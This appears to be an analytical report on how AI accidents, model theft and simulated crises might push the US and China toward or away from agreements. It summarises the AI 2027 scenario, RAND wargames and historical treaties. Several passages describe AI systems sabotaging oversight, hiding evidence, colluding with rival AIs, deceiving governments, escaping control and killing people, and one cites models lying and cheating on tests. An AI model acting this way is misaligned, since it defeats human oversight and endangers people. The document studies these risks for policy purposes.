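| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Voluntary guidelines |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not yet proved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding limits in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Non-binding plan |
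| COVID-19, from 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Limited treaty in 2025 |

Five famous cases cannot establish a rule, and knowing how each case ended may bias anyone filling in such a table. "Interests aligned" is especially suspect, since people tend to infer it from the agreement itself. All five events also had a suitable body, so comparing them cannot show how much such a body matters. The course of the 1986 negotiations is better evidence of that. A clear cause seems helpful but not essential, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole.

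An AI accident could easily do harm across borders, but the other conditions look less likely to be met. No international body for AI has the IAEA's combination of technical staff, treaty lawyers and members from both camps. Investigators might argue for months about whether a model, the company using it or a hostile attacker was to blame. But a simple agreement on warnings might only require them to establish whose system it was and that no government had sent it.

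### What an AI accident might do

Optimists argue that AI risk is too abstract for most politicians, and that one undeniable disaster would make it concrete enough to override rivalry. Chernobyl supports a modest version of this argument. The accident helped rivals agree on treaties for warnings and mutual aid, but the conference that adopted them also declared that nuclear energy would remain important. A comparable AI accident might lead the United States and China to accept a duty to report dangerous incidents while both kept building stronger systems. That would be a form of détente, but the race could continue much as before. Chernobyl gives much less support to hopes for a halt in AI development. The ozone treaty is the better precedent for real limits, but it depended on a substitute for the dangerous product, and nobody has a substitute for superintelligence.

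The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a milder test of the warning-shot idea. The chatbot reached about 100 million users in two months and led heads of government to discuss AI. A year later, the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and several countries set up institutes to test AI models. None of this produced a binding international limit on AI development.

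Pessimists expect people to ignore the warnings, explain them away or respond badly. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI models have already lied, cheated on tests and tried to escape in experiments, and that the public barely reacted. It argues that any AI weak enough for people to stop would also be weak enough for them to draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers might say that the world urgently needed better AI for defence.

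COVID-19 is the best evidence for this view. Researchers have long worried about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and a laboratory leak remains a possible origin of the pandemic. Yet by August 2025 there was still no global ban on such work, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Chernobyl is a partial counterexample. The G7 leaders explained the accident away to some extent by declaring that their own countries met "exacting standards", but in the same statement they asked for a treaty to ensure timely notice of future accidents.

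The kind of accident would also affect the response. If AI helped someone create a pandemic, investigators might never prove it. A cyberattack that cut off electricity would be harder to miss, but if it came during a dispute between Washington and Beijing, Americans would probably blame China more than AI. An impressive military use of AI would make other armed forces want it too. People also get used to a slow series of small incidents, each a little worse than the last.

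Some campaigners for a pause in AI development take a third position, that a warning shot works only if people already have a way to interpret it. They imagine an AI system that controls equipment in intensive-care wards and causes several thousand deaths. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the common cause, the public has settled on other explanations or lost interest. The campaigners conclude that they must do most of their persuading before the accident.

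The ozone case fits this argument well, because people had been warned in 1974 about what a thinning ozone layer would mean. But explaining the danger beforehand is not enough. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, opened in American cinemas twelve days before Three Mile Island. It probably made the public more afraid, but foreign governments still saw no need for a treaty. Experts had also warned of a pandemic for years before COVID-19. The argument is also hard to disprove, since its supporters can say after every failed warning that people were not prepared enough.

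Whether the United States and China share the same account of an AI accident matters a great deal. If American officials already see Chinese AI as the main danger, and Chinese officials see American AI that way, each side will take an accident as confirmation of what it believes. A year before Chernobyl, Soviet and Western experts had at least agreed on paper about which accidents were worth reporting.

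## Theft of a leading AI model: AI 2027 and the 2015 cyber agreement

The theft of an AI model has a culprit, whereas after an accident Washington and Beijing could at least agree that neither had wanted it. A theft also changes the gap in AI capability between the two countries, because whoever copies a model's weights has the model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what might happen next. In its scenario, China's theft of an American model leads to sabotage and a military stand-off. In the closest real precedent, Chinese hacking led to a cyber agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping in September 2015.

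### The theft of Agent-2

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, was written one period at a time and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It treats 2027 as the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but puts the chance of a later arrival above 50%.

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI in mid-2026, much of it in smuggled or outdated chips. Its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. OpenBrain already uses its own models to speed up its research, so a company with a weaker model also makes slower progress. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must therefore choose between stealing the current model and waiting for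 a better one.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain in February 2027 with help from insiders. OpenBrain has not released the model to the public, and uses it to triple the pace of its work on algorithms. A monitoring program detects the transfer early one morning, and OpenBrain tells the White House about the theft, which shows clear signs of a state operation.

In AI 2027, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power into a guarded zone cut off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan. The race becomes much more hostile but falls short of open conflict.

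The theft gives China a one-time gain. By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but it is short of chips and works at half OpenBrain's pace. Tighter American export controls are likely to widen the gap again. AI 2027's summary says the theft matters because it shortens the American lead and so increases the pressure to compete. That pressure has its greatest effect in the autumn.

### The leak and the vote

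In September 2027, researchers at OpenBrain find signs that Agent-4, a newer model that does most of the company's research, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It seems to be secretly sabotaging work that could expose it. The researchers want to stop using it until they know more, and in October someone leaks their memo about the problem to The New York Times.

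The leak is a warning shot that first changes American politics. Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee OpenBrain. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China and Russia join in.

The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against the model is inconclusive, and DeepCent is two months behind. Slowing down would give up the American lead unless the United States crippled the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both seem unlikely. The scenario splits into two endings here, with the committee voting 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

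AI 2027 presents both governments as driven by the size of the gap between them. The leader's advantage is expected to become decisive, so the race must end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". The theft narrows the gap, which makes slowing down look more dangerous to Americans. The leak gives them a reason to slow down anyway.

### Two endings and two treaties

In the race ending, China is three months behind by November 2027, and its leader offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. He fears that AI could let the United States overthrow his government, and his experts have convinced him that the systems may be misaligned. OpenBrain's executives argue that the US president shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees. During 2028 the American AI persuades US commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make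 the same argument about the United States in Beijing.

In that ending of AI 2027, the only US–China agreement comes in 2029. The two countries agree to end their arms build-up and to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish. The AIs proposed the replacement. Both are misaligned, and Consensus-1 serves their goals, killing nearly everyone in 2030.

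In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to weaker models that its staff can understand, and loses its lead. The president then uses emergency powers to sell OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power, giving it five times as much as DeepCent. China now fears falling hopelessly behind, asks for a mutual slowdown and considers war. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. They agree on nothing, because neither government wants to be seen giving in and neither believes the technology can prove the other's honesty.

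The AIs make this agreement too. In July 2028 the Chinese model, DeepCent-2, secretly tells the American one, Safer-4, that it cares nothing for China and is willing to betray it. They divide the resources of outer space roughly according to their power. They also draft a public treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want, enforced by another Consensus-1. Safer-4 reports the whole bargain to the White House, while Beijing hears only about the public treaty. Around 2030, after years of planning by the AIs on both sides, a bloodless coup removes the Chinese government.

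In both endings the weaker power asks for limits, as Ferguson would expect, and the stronger one refuses. Neither the theft nor the leak leads directly to a treaty. Governments sign one only after AI systems they cannot check tell them to, so the scenario is a poor guide to how people might negotiate after a crisis. The happier ending also benefits mainly Americans, so a Chinese official who took it seriously would have good reason to reject any treaty that an American AI had helped to write.

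### Would the theft go this way?

The theft itself is plausible. For *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) polled security professionals at workshops and found a strong consensus that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most, but other assessments support their view. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a specialist estimated that most leading companies could stop ordinary professional hackers and were working on defences against criminal syndicates. Stopping a determined state is much harder. AI Lab Watch, which reviews companies' safety promises, complains that Google DeepMind only recommends stronger protection for its most capable future models, without giving details.

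The speed of the discovery is less believable. In the story, OpenBrain notices at once, while Dean's forecast allows up to a month for the US government to find out. Real intruders have stayed hidden far longer. The hackers who took security-clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) were in its network for almost a year before anyone noticed them in April 2015. A leading model takes up terabytes, so it is harder to steal quietly than personnel files, but the thieves in the scenario have insiders to help them. A president who learned of a theft late, from ambiguous evidence, would probably not order sabotage within weeks.

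Max Harms doubts that China would try to steal the model. He was writing in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence. He thinks Chinese leaders are fairly comfortable following close behind and would rather steal algorithms than sacrifice spies for one set of weights. But he adds that this hardly affects the story, because the United States might react much the same way if it discovered that China had begun to nationalise its AI companies. If he is right, many events could set off the same escalation, so a forecaster should not tie it too closely to a theft.

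The AI Futures Project, whose researchers wrote the scenario, included a different objection in its round-up of responses. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the researchers had underestimated the chance that China would match or overtake the United States. If China caught up, it would have less reason to steal a model, and Americans would have no lead to protect by refusing a pause.

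Harms is harsher about the slowdown ending, which he says contains "wildly optimistic miracles". It does need a lot to go right. Researchers have to catch Agent-4 lying, find a way to build a trustworthy successor within months and regain the lead, while China decides against a war that it has seriously considered. The small committee that controls the world's most powerful AI then has to use it fairly decently. AI 2027 concedes much of this. It says that the race ending was written first, as the more plausible one, and that the slowdown ending came from looking for the likeliest way humans could stay in control from the same starting point. A footnote calls it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4 at all. AI 2027 also says that neither ending is a recommendation.

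### Could anyone verify the agreement?

An appendix to the scenario compares four ways of checking that neither side is cheating. Intelligence agencies could look for large training runs, but a country might hide one on a well-guarded server. Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off, which is the most reliable method but extremely expensive. Devices attached to the chips could report how the chips are being used, if both countries helped design and install the devices and inspectors checked them for tampering. Better lie detectors might allow each government to question the other's officials, but today's detectors do not work well, and politicians would have little enthusiasm for using them.

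The paper does not claim that any of these would find every chip. It argues that a small amount of cheating would not matter for a while. If a country secretly kept 5% of its computing power running, its research would proceed at roughly 5% of its former speed. Over several years, though, the country that was better at smuggling chips would gain an advantage.

Consensus-1 is meant to solve that problem. Each country replaces its chips with new ones that can run only the treaty-keeping AI. If one side broke the agreement when the work was 30% complete, it would have to fight 30% of its own infrastructure as well as its rival. AI 2027 acknowledges that nobody can build such a system today, because it requires a reliable way to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. In the scenario's race ending, which lacks such a method, the inspectors do their job and both countries install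 the right chips, but the software on them is hostile to humanity. Verifying hardware is already difficult, and it would leave open the more dangerous question of whether the AI has the intended goals.

### The follow-up with several companies

A researcher working with the AI 2027 team published another version in early 2026, partly because no American company had pulled ahead as OpenBrain does in the original. Three companies are now within a month of one another. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both co-wrote the original, helped choose the events and found them at least plausible.

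This version also includes an accident in which four intensive-care patients die after one company's model removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster. Congress requires developers to hand over their leading models for national-security testing and provides $1.5 billion for safety research, but relations with China do not change.

China steals Agent-2 as before. In October 2027 it also steals Agent-4, and this time Agent-4 lets the thieves in and hides the evidence. US officials don't discover the theft. They learn only that China suddenly has a far better model, and they respond by merging US AI projects. The scenario partly answers the objection about detection, since a theft could intensify the race even if the victim never found out.

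By the end of the year, a drone attack on a data centre and threats of worse have led the powers to negotiate. Their treaty is much more painful than the one in the original story. For the first few months, governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. The AIs have again secretly divided up outer space and designed a Consensus-1 to enforce their bargain. The author tried other endings and was surprised to arrive at one so similar to the original slowdown. He could not tell whether the similarity reflected something real or only his lack of imagination. Because he borrowed Consensus-1 from AI 2027, the resemblance is weak evidence that such a deal is likely.

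In July 2026 the AI 2027 team recommended a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander, said the new scenario was a wish-list, whereas AI 2027 had been a forecast, and asked which politician could possibly put such a deal together. The American and Chinese presidents did make a deal in 2015 after a series of thefts, but they promised far less than the slowdown would require.

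### The 2015 agreement and what followed

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with such thefts, and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in response. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their work. The OPM breach, which became public in June, exposed the records of about 22 million people. In late August, a few weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington, newspapers reported that the US was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

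Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, to Washington for four days of talks. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. They also set up regular meetings between ministers and a hotline for urgent cases.

The promise did not cover spying for national security, so it would have allowed the OPM breach, the most alarming of the hacks. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, said American agencies would have done the same given the chance. The agreement was possible partly because it left both countries' intelligence services free to do the spying they considered their real work.

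The security company FireEye published the best-known measurement in June 2016. It studied 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups it believed were based in China, and found that the number had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributed it partly to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the public exposure of Chinese hackers, as well as to American pressure. Its figures also cover only the intrusions it detected, so the count would have fallen if hackers had become better at avoiding detection. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts to hack seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement was announced.

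A year after the agreement, commercial hacking was down and the ministers were meeting, but by late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking its promise. That December the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against companies in many countries. By then the two governments were in a trade war. In 2020 Washington closed the Chinese consulate in Houston, which it called a centre for espionage and the theft of research.

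The agreement probably reduced commercial hacking for a time, or at least kept it low after other causes had reduced it. The United States had a specific complaint, a punishment ready and a date by which Xi would want the matter settled. In AI 2027 the president responds to the theft with sabotage instead, though more is at stake. The trade secrets stolen before 2015 were valuable, but nobody thought they would decide which country dominated the world.

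A promise not to steal weights would also be harder to define than the promise of 2015. A leading model is a commercial product, but it may also be a cyber weapon and a tool for designing other weapons. China could say that it had stolen one for national security, which the 2015 terms allow, and the United States would want to remain free to spy on Chinese models for the same reason. Insights about algorithms are also worth stealing. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that they are scattered through code, documents and people's memories, so companies cannot secure them in one place. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

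### AI-run espionage and copied answers

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude's output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for others to check its claims. The Chinese government repeated that it opposed hacking.

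The report gave members of Congress a new worry but had little visible effect on relations between the two governments. Trump and Xi had agreed on a trade truce two weeks earlier and wanted to keep it. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200. The Financial Times reported that month that his administration had halted plans to punish the Ministry of State Security for breaking into American telephone networks, to avoid endangering the truce. Both leaders had something to lose from a quarrel, and the accusation was easier to leave unanswered because it came from a private company.

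The disputes over copying have lasted longer. Developers can train one model on another's answers, a technique called distillation, to acquire some of its abilities without taking its weights. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic cited this as a reason for strict controls on chip exports, which it had long supported and which would also hurt its Chinese competitors. Critics replied that the American companies had themselves trained on other people's writing without asking.

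In April the White House took up the complaint when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused organisations based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. He said the government would share information about the copying with American companies. Trump still went to Beijing the following month. The accusations strengthened the case for export controls in Washington, but they did not produce a crisis like the one in AI 2027. This kind of copying does not force a president to respond suddenly to a rival's theft of the country's best model. It goes on for months through thousands of accounts, which a company can close when it finds them, and nobody can say exactly how much it contributes to a Chinese model.

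## How officials respond to simulated AI crises

In AI 2027, a fictional president responds to the theft of an AI model with sabotage. Since 2025, RAND has put current and former US officials, along with many analysts, through simulated crises of this kind and recorded their advice. After a simulated cyberattack from an unknown source, participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. Their advice on how to respond to news of China's progress in AI depended largely on whether they feared China or AI more.

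### Two hours in the Situation Room

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises adapt a format its researchers developed for earlier security problems. The reason for running them, according to Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) in *Infinite Potential*, is that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly in advance, so its policy will more likely develop through crises and particular incidents. Many AI scenarios rest on a similar assumption.

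A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to sixteen players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players represent the interests of a department but do not have to imitate whoever runs it now. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. They discuss what the event means, consider options prepared by their imaginary staffs and recommend a response. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. The facilitator then asks what they think of their first recommendation.

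Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts later search the notes for the judgments the advice depended on and for powers and plans the players wished they had. The result is a list of themes, with very little information about how many players wanted each thing. Girven, who works on the exercises, describes their aim as "not prediction but preparedness". By autumn 2025 his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, and the number of sessions has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

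### A cyberattack with no known author

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries suffer similar attacks, and the US government cannot work out who is responsible.

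All four groups spent part of the first turn discussing who was behind the attack, because the best response to one culprit would be a mistake against another. If China had launched it, players considered it an act of war and wanted to act assertively to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If the attack came from AI agents that nobody controlled, Washington would need Beijing's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading, and that help would be hard to ask for while mobilising against China near Taiwan.

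In the second turn, set a week later, investigators trace the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and are taking over factories. Nobody knows the agents' goals. All four groups now said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wished the two governments had already set up a back channel and used it to learn about the danger. But players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency.

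The same deaths in Los Angeles could therefore lead to a military build-up around Taiwan or to joint emergency work with Beijing, depending on what the investigators found. Scenario writers might do better to branch the story when investigators attribute the attack than when the attack happens.

The week between the two turns is dangerous for the same reason. If the president had mobilised forces on the second day, he would have found it hard to stand them down on the eighth, since China would probably have mobilised too. Players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was guilty. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. None of these steps threatens China, but players also said that not knowing whether more attacks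 were coming would push them towards more aggressive action.

The response was still complicated once the real culprit was known. Every group wanted to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide, so an effective counterattack might have had to reach computers in China, and Beijing might not have accepted that as self-defence. One group pointed out that the agents had probably also compromised much of the telephone network. An incident channel that depended on ordinary networks could therefore fail in this kind of emergency.

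In every group, at least some players thought that defending against AI-run attacks would require better AI, and they wanted plans to keep developing it during the crisis. Pessimists about warning shots expect people to draw this lesson when a terrorist misuses AI, but these players drew it even though AI agents were acting on their own.

### When the surprise is Chinese progress

In the Two Moonshots scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks the government for direct support. Nobody has been attacked, and it is clear who is doing what.

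Over six runs of the simulation, players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI as a threat to humanity recommended hindering the Chinese programme or speeding up the American one. Those who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach a friendly understanding with China.

Players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views on this question also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American developers but make relations with China less stable in a crisis.

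The briefing gave players little basis for answering these questions. The 12-month target showed only what Chinese leaders hoped for, and the American company had an obvious interest in being believed. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly, but they had to give their advice before anyone could. They probably relied on what they already believed about AI.

Officials often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation for American developers, and discussed giving those developers access to classified data. These measures are ordinary in a race, and in this scenario a report about a rival's plans was enough for officials to consider them.

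Players were more aggressive in Cyber Surprise, a scenario that combines Chinese AI progress with an attack. Six groups played it in 2025, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's findings. The players included RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior security officials.

In this scenario, China has developed an AI system called LING MAO that can write, analyse and repair software. American intelligence agencies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks as LING MAO fixes the weaknesses they relied on. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Attacks also cripple Taiwan's systems just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but does not prove its guilt. LING MAO may have escaped its operators' control, or a third party may be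 exploiting the confusion.

Many players argued for sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks while it lasted. Others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it", a phrase from nuclear strategy for the pressure to fire weapons before an enemy can destroy them.

LING MAO's first known effect was to repair Chinese software, a defensive use that American companies would like for their own models. But the repairs closed off American spying, so they looked like a loss to Washington. The suggestion that the United States might steal the model reverses the theft in AI 2027, in which China steals an American model. Americans were considering theft because they were afraid of falling behind.

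The players also did not know how far comparable American models had progressed, so they could not tell whether China had a lasting lead or one that an American company would close in a few months. By contrast, American officials in the late 1950s knew how many missiles the United States had, even though they were badly wrong about Soviet missiles.

### How beliefs fill the gaps

Doubt about who was responsible mattered less in Cyber Surprise than in Robot Insurgency. Players in Cyber Surprise never learned who was behind the attacks, yet many still wanted to act against LING MAO, the Chinese system. The most likely reason is that they already had a motive. They had heard about LING MAO before the attacks began, and it threatened the American position whether or not it had attacked anyone. The scenarios differ in too many ways to test this explanation, but it suggests that uncertainty about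 who attacked restrains a government mainly when it has no other reason to act.

Prior beliefs can also determine how officials read the evidence. Take two imaginary advisers after the Los Angeles attack, who agree that the culprit must be either China or uncontrolled AI agents. One starts out 70% sure that it was China, and the other only 20% sure. Investigators then find a clue that is twice as likely to appear if China is guilty. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the first adviser's estimate rises to

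(0.7 × 2) / (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.82.

The second adviser's estimate rises to 33%. The two advisers have seen the same clue but would still give the president opposite advice. Suppose an AI developer then hands over records of an escape, and this evidence is 50 times as likely if uncontrolled agents are to blame. The estimates fall to about 9% and 1%, and the advisers largely agree. Investigators may well find only weak clues in the first days after a cyberattack and strong evidence only weeks later, so early decisions depend heavily on what officials believed beforehand.

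Even if China were behind an attack, officials might struggle to establish that. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report describes seven "societal warfare" games, run between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond. They found it hard to distinguish home-grown protest from foreign influence, or a foreign attack from domestic sabotage.

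A vivid crisis may change what people are willing to do without changing their general views on cooperation. Two small survey experiments in the United States, with 39 and 40 participants, tried to change attitudes towards international cooperation on AI. The first asked people a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligence. The second asked them to imagine being president after an AI breakthrough in China and decide whether to order a preventive military strike. Neither had a statistically significant effect on support for cooperation.

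The experiments were too small to rule out a moderate effect. If each split its participants evenly into two groups, it was more likely than not to miss any effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. Agreement that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI also had little room to rise, because it already averaged more than 6 on a seven-point scale.

In the crisis scenario, 90% of conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20% of liberals, although the two groups did not differ significantly in their attitudes to cooperation. Polls that find broad support for international cooperation may therefore be poor predictors of what the same people would accept after a Chinese breakthrough.

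### Advice without an opponent

Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations rather than officials. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials. Every player took an American role, so the exercises don't show whether Chinese officials facing the same attack would suspect Washington first.

Nobody played China, and the second turn followed a script, so players who recommended sabotaging LING MAO never had to deal with Beijing's response. The exercises can show that people with relevant experience are willing to escalate, but not what would happen if they did.

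RAND also had no control group, such as groups that were told who carried out the Los Angeles attack, whose advice could be compared with that of the others. In the first turn, players mostly said what they would do if China, terrorists or AI agents turned out to be guilty, which is easier than ordering it. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between its four runs. They have suggested future versions in which players can analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those with the original would show more clearly how much attribution matters.

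RAND's later report on loss of control, *Infinite Potential*, combines 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. That is a much larger sample, but the games used five different scenarios, including one about European energy, so combining them does not solve the problem. The Hoover wargame, by contrast, put 48 teams through versions of one crisis and varied the details. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) argue for going further and using games as experiments that are played many times. They point out that historians almost never see a leader prepare an attack, receive a threat and change his mind, but the organisers of a game can watch it happen.

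An AI system could play the missing opponent. In an exercise on 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing. The agent's designers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Such an agent can at least react to what the American players do. But past hacking operations are a poor guide to how Xi would behave if he wanted to end a crisis, and an agent trained on them may be too ready to attack.

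RAND has also built games with a wider scope. Tsunami is about how AGI might change relations between states (RAND, *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, 2025). Breakwater is about when rivals might attack each other's AI programmes (RAND, *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026).

### Intelligence Rising

The game Intelligence Rising does include players on the Chinese side. Players represent governments and companies, such as China, the United States, Google and Baidu, that compete to develop AI capable of transforming society. The story lasts long enough for American elections to change the government. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

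The facilitators list players' theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events across all the games. If thefts happen both in games that end well and in games that end badly, they can't explain much of the difference. Other events might matter more, including unexpected crises, which the facilitators say could dramatically alter the course of AI development.

Companies typically sided with their own governments. When one bloc was about to win the race, the losing bloc often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Players sometimes fought over Taiwan earlier in the game, which could disrupt the supply of chips but did not determine the outcome. Cooperation was difficult and usually required governments to take charge of their companies or form partnerships with them. Players often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety.

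Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. The facilitators came to see an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical. They also became more willing to accept China winning the race, especially if Western states had such a guarantee. Washington would provide half of that guarantee if it reassured Beijing early, as Brundage and Werner propose.

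The 43 games are weaker evidence than they might appear, because the conclusions come from the recollections of three senior facilitators. A specialist led a structured process to gather these recollections, but people tend to remember dramatic games better than dull ones. Intelligence Rising is also partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so its designers may have made uncoordinated races more disastrous than they would be in reality. Still, the losing side's frequent use of force fits what RAND found in Cyber Surprise, where players also feared permanently losing their position.

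### Exercises in Canada and Europe

Officials from countries with no realistic chance of leading the AI race may see these crises differently. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss the future of AI. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, hosted the meeting with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister.

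Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the five versions of 2030 that the participants considered. In the first, AI progress has stalled. In the second, AI is much more advanced but still short of AGI, and society has become dangerously dependent on it. The other three involve superintelligence controlled by several rivals, by a single actor, or by nobody.

The report on the workshop concludes that managing the risks will probably require cooperation between rival AI powers. The participants' recommendations included arms control agreements and possible rules for sabotage and retaliation, so that neither side would escalate suddenly or by mistake. The players in Cyber Surprise were considering sabotage without any such rules. If Washington and Beijing are unwilling to cooperate for now, the report urges other governments to prepare agreements that the two could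 join later. A draft would then be ready if a crisis made both governments more willing.

The setting probably favoured these conclusions. Participants had a full day and did not have to respond to an attack, and Canada had no lead in AI to protect. The hosts had also given participants a background paper, and the think tank's programme on AI risks exists to promote international governance.

Three European exercises came closer to RAND's American ones. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer has the government's financial backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer openly releases the weights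 of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the government can no longer limit the damage by pressuring one company.

Even with criminals as a common enemy, the officials debated whether to share information about the attacks widely, including with potential adversaries, or only with a small group of trusted allies. Information that helps a rival defend itself may also show it how the attacks work. The officials concluded that they needed international arrangements ready to start quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and wanted governments to agree beforehand on what counts as one.

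Ministers who acted against FlowGPT's developer would be admitting that they had backed a dangerous product and would be damaging a company they regarded as a national asset, a political difficulty missing from the American scenarios. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on the developer's account. An American administration would face similar pressures if a favoured American company's AI agents broke into Chinese networks, and it might delay telling Beijing for as long as the company's explanation left room for doubt.

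## When a rival seems close to superintelligence

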